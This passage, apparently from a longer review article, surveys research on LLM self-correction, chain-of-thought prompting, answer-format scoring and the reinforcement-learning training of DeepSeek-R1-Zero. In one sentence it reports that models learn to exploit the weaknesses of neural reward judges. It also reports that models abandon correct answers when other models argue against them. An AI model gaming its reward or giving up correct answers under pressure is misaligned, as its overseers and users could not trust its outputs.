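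| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

On BoolQ, the gate made revision useful rather than harmful for Qwen2.5-7B. It added almost nothing to revision alone for Llama, and it eliminated a gain of nearly 28 points for Qwen3-Coder. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the records aren't enough to confirm that the training and test questions were separate for every model. The gate also received outside feedback during training, since it learned from correct answers.

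*Reinforcement Inference* (2026) describes a simpler rule, under which the model is asked again only when it was uncertain. This selected 7,347 of 12,032 questions, and accuracy on them rose from 42.62% to 80.79%, which raised overall accuracy from 60.72% to 84.03%. Because the jump is so large, the second prompt may have led the model to reason in a way the first had not, rather than to find errors in its earlier reasoning.

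More rounds of revision don't reliably help either. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found that on 2025 AIME problems, repeated reflection sometimes raised a model's success rate sharply and sometimes left it unchanged or lowered it.

### Training with feedback, answering without it

A model can also learn to correct itself with the help of a checker, and then do so without one. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini models this way in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The instruction to revise was the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so it didn't reveal whether the answer needed correcting.

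They first tried the more obvious approach of training the model to imitate examples of good revisions. The table gives Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on MATH problems, with "fixed" and "spoiled" again as percentages of all problems.

| Training examples | First answer | Second answer | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| The model's own successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4 | 19.6 |
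| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers paired with right ones | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Imitation mostly taught the model to keep its first answers. It stopped changing right answers to wrong ones, but it corrected few more wrong answers than before. In the last row, revision never changed whether an answer was right. Kumar and colleagues also found that, during training, one model got better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting the new ones it was making itself.

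SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, so the model learns to correct mistakes it still makes. Rewarding correct final answers isn't enough, because the model can earn that reward by getting the first answer right and then repeating it. SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the model learns to improve its second answer while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. In the second, it learns to improve both answers, with a bonus when the second is better than the first.

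In one example, the trained model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It correctly multiplied the numbers to get 192 but gave the remainder as 1. When asked to correct any error, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, and got 24, which leaves the right remainder, 3.

SCoRe's headline gain of 15.6 points on MATH measures how much training improved the change in accuracy from the first answer to the second. The original model lost 11.2 points by revising its answers, while the trained model gained about 4.4, a real improvement in a setting where most earlier methods had gained nothing.

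Later work has tried to give models more practice at correcting wrong answers. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) points out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, a wrong attempt followed by a right one is too rare to teach much. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes S²R, a method that trains checking and correcting separately. *ThinkTwice* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to refine its solutions, with an instruction that never reveals whether the solution is right. Many reasoning models check their work within a single chain of thought.

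A model that has learned to revise when asked may still abandon correct answers when challenged. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, tested this by having other models argue against a model's answer. Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer 53.3% of the time when it was right and the challenger was wrong, and 84.1% of the time when it was wrong and the challenger was right. For Gemma-2-9B the figures were 25.1% and 93.2%, so it usually abandoned its first answer whether or not that answer was right. Training these models with SCoRe improved their first answers, but they still abandoned right ones about as often as before.

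Abbasloo and Cheng then trained each model to argue against its own answer, decide whether the argument was sound, and answer again. The reward depended on both the decision and the answers, and it penalized abandoning a right answer as much as refusing a valid correction. Against eleven leading models, the trained versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B gave up right answers less often than versions trained in more usual ways, by an average of 25.3 and 36.1 percentage points respectively. During training, the models wrote all the criticism themselves, but the reward still came from comparing their answers with the correct ones.

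## Do current models still need to be told to reason?

In 2022, adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt roughly quadrupled GPT-3's accuracy on GSM8K. Many models now write out their steps when given only the question, and worked examples make some of them less accurate. Much of the guidance they need has moved from the prompt into training, where a program marks the model's answers right or wrong, as in SCoRe.

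### Worked solutions among the less likely replies

Even early models could sometimes reason without a prompt telling them to. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) tested pretrained models, which have learned only to continue text, on questions in a plain question-and-answer format. With greedy decoding, the models usually answered immediately and were often wrong.

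Their method, *chain-of-thought decoding*, changes only the first token of the reply. A program takes the ten most likely first tokens and continues each one greedily to produce ten replies. In one question, a man buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that price. The right total is $64. The most likely reply from PaLM-2 Large was $60. The reply that began with the tenth most likely token worked through the discount and reached $64.

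The program then has to choose among the ten replies, and it does so by the model's confidence in the answer:

Δ = average over the answer's tokens of (probability of the likeliest token − probability of the next likeliest).

The model's confidence in its answer (Δ) was 0.994 when it worked through the steps and 0.029 with greedy decoding. Wang and Zhou checked 100 GSM8K questions by hand, and the reply with the highest confidence contained step-by-step reasoning for 88 of them.

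| Method on GSM8K | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy reply | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Majority vote among ten sampled replies | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Chain-of-thought decoding with ten replies | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| One reply after "Let's think step by step" | 17.5% | 75.1% |

Voting also used ten replies, so having more attempts explains little of the gain. Ordinary sampling rarely helps because the first token nearly always begins a direct answer.

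The hidden solutions were mostly short. The models could find correct chains of one or two steps but struggled with three or more. On the hardest arithmetic expressions, the method raised PaLM-2's accuracy only from 0% to 16%. Wang and Zhou think prompts mostly bring out an existing ability on familiar problems, while on unfamiliar synthetic tasks the demonstrations teach a procedure. The experiments with base-9 addition also suggest this.

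Trying lower-ranked first tokens helped less for models that had been through *instruction tuning*, which is extra training on instructions and good responses. Wang and Zhou infer that this training had already moved most of the worked solutions near the top of the ranking. If so, prompts that ask for reasoning should help less as instruction tuning improves.

### The bare question against worked examples

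*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) tested this on GSM8K with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mathstral is a Mistral model specialized in mathematics, and the other two are general-purpose. For prompts with demonstrations, the table gives the best result obtained with 1 to 16 of them. The last two columns use solutions the model itself wrote for training problems, given either the question alone or the question with the step-by-step sentence.

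| Model | Question alone | "Let's think step by step" | Human-written demonstrations | Own demonstrations | Own, written step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 83.6% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 89.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 84.4% |

Human-written demonstrations lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Qwen's score fell by much less than Pushkin and colleagues suggest. They write that Qwen never exceeded 83.4% with such demonstrations, but their results include 87.6% with four of them, one point below its score when given the question alone.

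Llama still needed guidance, and one example suggests why. In the problem, someone spills one liter from 10 liters of orange drink that is two-thirds water, then mixes the rest with 15 liters of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The task is to find how much water is in the mixture. Mathstral calculated 6 liters of water from the orange drink and 9 from the pineapple drink, and answered 15. Llama began with "16 liters", reached 15 partway through its explanation, and then returned to 16. If a prompt makes Llama reason first, it has no earlier wrong answer to try to justify.

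Pushkin and colleagues explain the results as a tradeoff between guidance and distraction. A demonstration shows the model how to reason, but the model also has to adapt to someone else's style and format, and may pick up irrelevant content. Once a model reasons well unprompted, the guidance helps it little, but the distraction still hurts its performance. Mathstral's results support this explanation. With eight demonstrations, it scored 73.0% when people had written them and 83.3% when it had written them itself.

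Another possible explanation is that GSM8K's human solutions are usually only a few short lines, so a model that imitates them writes less working than it needs. The accuracy figures fit this explanation about as well as they fit distraction.

### Wrong answers and wrongly formatted answers

A model can also lose points for a correct solution if the scoring program can't find the answer. To separate these errors from wrong solutions, Pushkin and colleagues scored the same solutions in two ways. First, they used a program that looked for a number after the four hash signs that mark answers in GSM8K. Second, they prompted the model again to return only its final number. The table gives Qwen's accuracy by number of human-written demonstrations.

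| Scoring | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number after the marker | 3.0% | 14.7% | 52.8% | 72.9% | 81.1% |
| Further prompt for the number | 86.9% | 85.8% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 84.5% |

Qwen learned from the examples to write the marker, which was missing or unusable in 96.5% of its replies after one demonstration. The first scoring method makes this look like learning arithmetic. After the further prompt, at most 0.6% of Mathstral's answers were invalid, so its ten-point loss must come from mistakes in its solutions. Having to follow a format could still have contributed to those mistakes.

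Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a similar fault in widely used evaluation software. It took the last number in a reply as the answer, even though the prompt had told the model to put its answer in a box. With that corrected, recent models with up to 72 billion parameters usually did at least as well on GSM8K and MATH without demonstrations as with them. Llama 2 7B and the very small Llama 3.2 1B still did better with demonstrations. All of these prompts told the model to reason step by step, so the comparison tested only the effect of demonstrations.

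When Cheng and colleagues replaced half the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX", Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy barely changed. They conclude that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations. This is hard to reconcile with Mathstral's results, because ignored text can't lower a model's score by ten points. Perhaps Mathstral follows its examples more closely.

Better demonstrations can still help, at least compared with poor ones. Yang and colleagues used long solutions from reasoning models as demonstrations for ordinary models. The pretrained version of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 31.0% to 42.5% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 77.0% on GSM8K with short demonstrations, 82.5% with long ones from one reasoning model and 62.0% with long ones from another. The 82.5% is only about a point above the 81.4% that Pushkin and colleagues got from the same model with a single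 sentence.

### Less is known about newer models

The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and GSM8K is easy by current standards. The advice against giving reasoning models demonstrations comes partly from their developers. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that few-shot prompts consistently worsened DeepSeek-R1's performance. They recommend describing only the problem and the output format.

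Models without a built-in reasoning mode can still gain from the instruction. *QuantumBench* (2025) tested it on ten such models with questions about quantum science. Some of the strongest, including Qwen3-Max and GPT-4.1, gained the most, while many weaker models barely improved. Pushkin and colleagues expect the instruction to become useless as models get better, but this result suggests that its usefulness also depends on how hard the questions are. A strong model may show its working on a grade-school problem without being told to, but still benefit from the instruction on a harder one.

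Results also vary widely between models on the same task. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% at one level of difficulty and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. Formatting was again part of the problem. At another level, the prompt made 11 of 13 models worse at producing valid JSON, the strict data format the test required. Mistral-7B's share of valid replies fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

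Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School found this kind of instability more generally. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* reports that small changes in the prompt or the scoring can produce very different results from the same model. An estimate of how much a reasoning prompt helps therefore means little without the model, the task and the scoring rule.

### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason

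DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, is the clearest example of a model that learned long reasoning without human-written examples of it. The developers started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained model, and skipped the usual stage of training on good responses. Each training step worked like this:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.
2. A program gave each attempt a reward. One part was for a correct final answer, or for code that passed a set of tests. The other part, with the same weight, was for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format.
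3. For each question, the program compared every attempt with the other 15.
4. The training algorithm made the text of the better attempts more likely and that of the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step uses the formula

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards,

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. Suppose four attempts are right and earn 1, twelve are wrong and earn 0, and all have the right format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

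The reward did not depend on how R1-Zero reasoned. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its replies grew much longer. It checked its work more often and tried alternative approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

R1-Zero did have help, however, from both its prompt and external feedback. The training prompt described an assistant that first thinks about the reasoning and then answers. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, so the checker graded about 5.3 million attempts. The grades didn't explain mistakes or contain solutions, but each one depended on a correct answer or a set of tests from outside the model.

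This kind of training works best when a program can reliably check the result. Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning, because models learn to exploit its weaknesses. For tasks such as writing, which no program can check reliably, they used data from human annotators and applied reinforcement learning only briefly. They also trained the released DeepSeek-R1 on thousands of examples of more readable, conversational reasoning, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

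### Did the base model already have the ability?

R1-Zero's developers describe their results as evidence that pretrained models have a lot of untapped potential. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds anything to that potential or only makes it easier to reach. They usually compare the trained model with its *base model*, the version before reinforcement learning, on *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

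Pass@k can give very different results for small and large k. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). With a large k, pass@k therefore measures how many problems the model can solve, even if it rarely does.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead of its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1%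 to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

They conclude that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. They contrast this training with *distillation*, in which a smaller model trains on reasoning written by a stronger one. A distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Its training data included the stronger model's reasoning, so it had something new to learn.

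Guessing could produce some of the base models' correct answers, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result. Someone who picked at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one sound explanation for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and for 5 of 6 AIME problems, though six problems is a very small sample. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

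In a test on only two problems, the base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replies that correct reasoning matters as well as a correct final answer. It found that the limits of base models became clear on difficult new benchmarks, where guessing seldom works. It also describes work in which a trained model kept its advantage in pass@k on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) cites a stronger result by Liu and colleagues (not the group behind generated-knowledge prompting). With enough training on new kinds of task, their model found solution paths that its base model lacked entirely.

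The two sides may have reached different results because they studied training runs of different lengths. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would surpass the base model. The reward formula also allows for both results. A model can learn only from questions on which its attempts earn different rewards, so it has to start with questions close to those it can already solve. But improving on those may bring harder questions within reach, and a long run could repeat this many times.

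### Sharpening, and a few borrowed tokens

If training only makes existing solutions more likely, a different way of sampling might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a *power distribution*. They sampled each reply z in proportion to p(z)^α, where p(z) is the probability that the base model writes z and α is greater than 1. When α is 4, a reply that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

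Sampling from this distribution exactly would require summing over every possible reply. As *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains, Karan and Du instead use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model rewrites part of a reply, and the program keeps or rejects the new version based on how the two versions' probabilities compare. Karan and Du report that, without training or a checker, this method is about as accurate as reinforcement learning and sometimes more accurate.

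The result has not held up on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied power sampling to Qwen3-4B-Base. Power sampling raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On AIME problems, it gave no consistent gain. Replies were limited to 8,192 tokens, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, so a higher limit might have helped.

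To find the decisions that accounted for the trained model's advantage, they then ran both models side by side on 120 AIME problems and changed some of the base model's tokens as it wrote.

| Change to the base model's reply | Accuracy with one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| First word is always "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same first word, and the base model's own top choice wherever the two models' top choices differ | 14.7% |
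| The trained model's top choice wherever the two differ | 18.4% |
| None (the trained model writes everything) | 19.3% |

The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the model to start with that word before training recovered about a third of the gain. Similarly, in chain-of-thought decoding, a different first token led the model into a worked solution. Forcing the first word is a very small form of prompt guidance, and training evidently made it unnecessary.

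Most of the gain came from later decisions. The program used the trained model's token at only about 4% of positions, but replies averaged 6,217 tokens, so each included around 250 tokens from the trained model. The program also needed the trained model to select which tokens to change and what to replace them with. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit. The base model can evidently write most of a good solution, but it doesn't reliably make the choices the solution depends on.

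Venhoff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of that work, reasoning models mainly learn *when* to use behaviors such as backtracking and checking, which base models already have. For a person with one hard problem to solve, a model that has learned when to check has gained a real ability, even if the base model would have checked at the right moment once in several hundred attempts.

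### When a model has to write its reasoning at all

A model that needs no prompt to reason may still need to write its reasoning down. R1-Zero wrote more as it improved, and when He and colleagues removed the written reasoning of open reasoning models, accuracy on contest mathematics fell sharply. Filler tokens provide only a modest part of the benefit of written reasoning.

The best broad evidence on where written reasoning helps comes from ordinary models in 2024. By then, systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out steps when given a reasoning problem, so researchers had to tell them not to reason to get a comparison. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with 14 models on 20 datasets and also collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 earlier papers.

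In the earlier papers, chains of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbol-manipulation tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain and 56.1% without one. Sprague and colleagues don't count that 0.7-point difference as an improvement, because the chains also used more computation. Their own experiments showed the same pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and almost none on commonsense questions or reading comprehension.

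On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain from written reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. The equals sign is a rough marker of mathematics, since its presence partly depends on whether the model wrote out a calculation. Written reasoning helped mainly with solving problems rather than setting them up, for example as equations, and an external solver did the solving better.

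In later reasoning models, the benefit of reasoning doesn't divide so neatly between mathematics and everything else. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested GPT-5 at several levels of reasoning effort. From the minimal level to the highest, its score rose from 70.2% to 88.6% for following instructions, but only from 76.2% to 79.6% on questions about long texts. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.6% on instructions with its thinking mode on and 75.0% with it off, a difference not much larger than the margins of error. Both models can reason without being told to in the prompt, but someone still chooses the effort level or switches thinking on.
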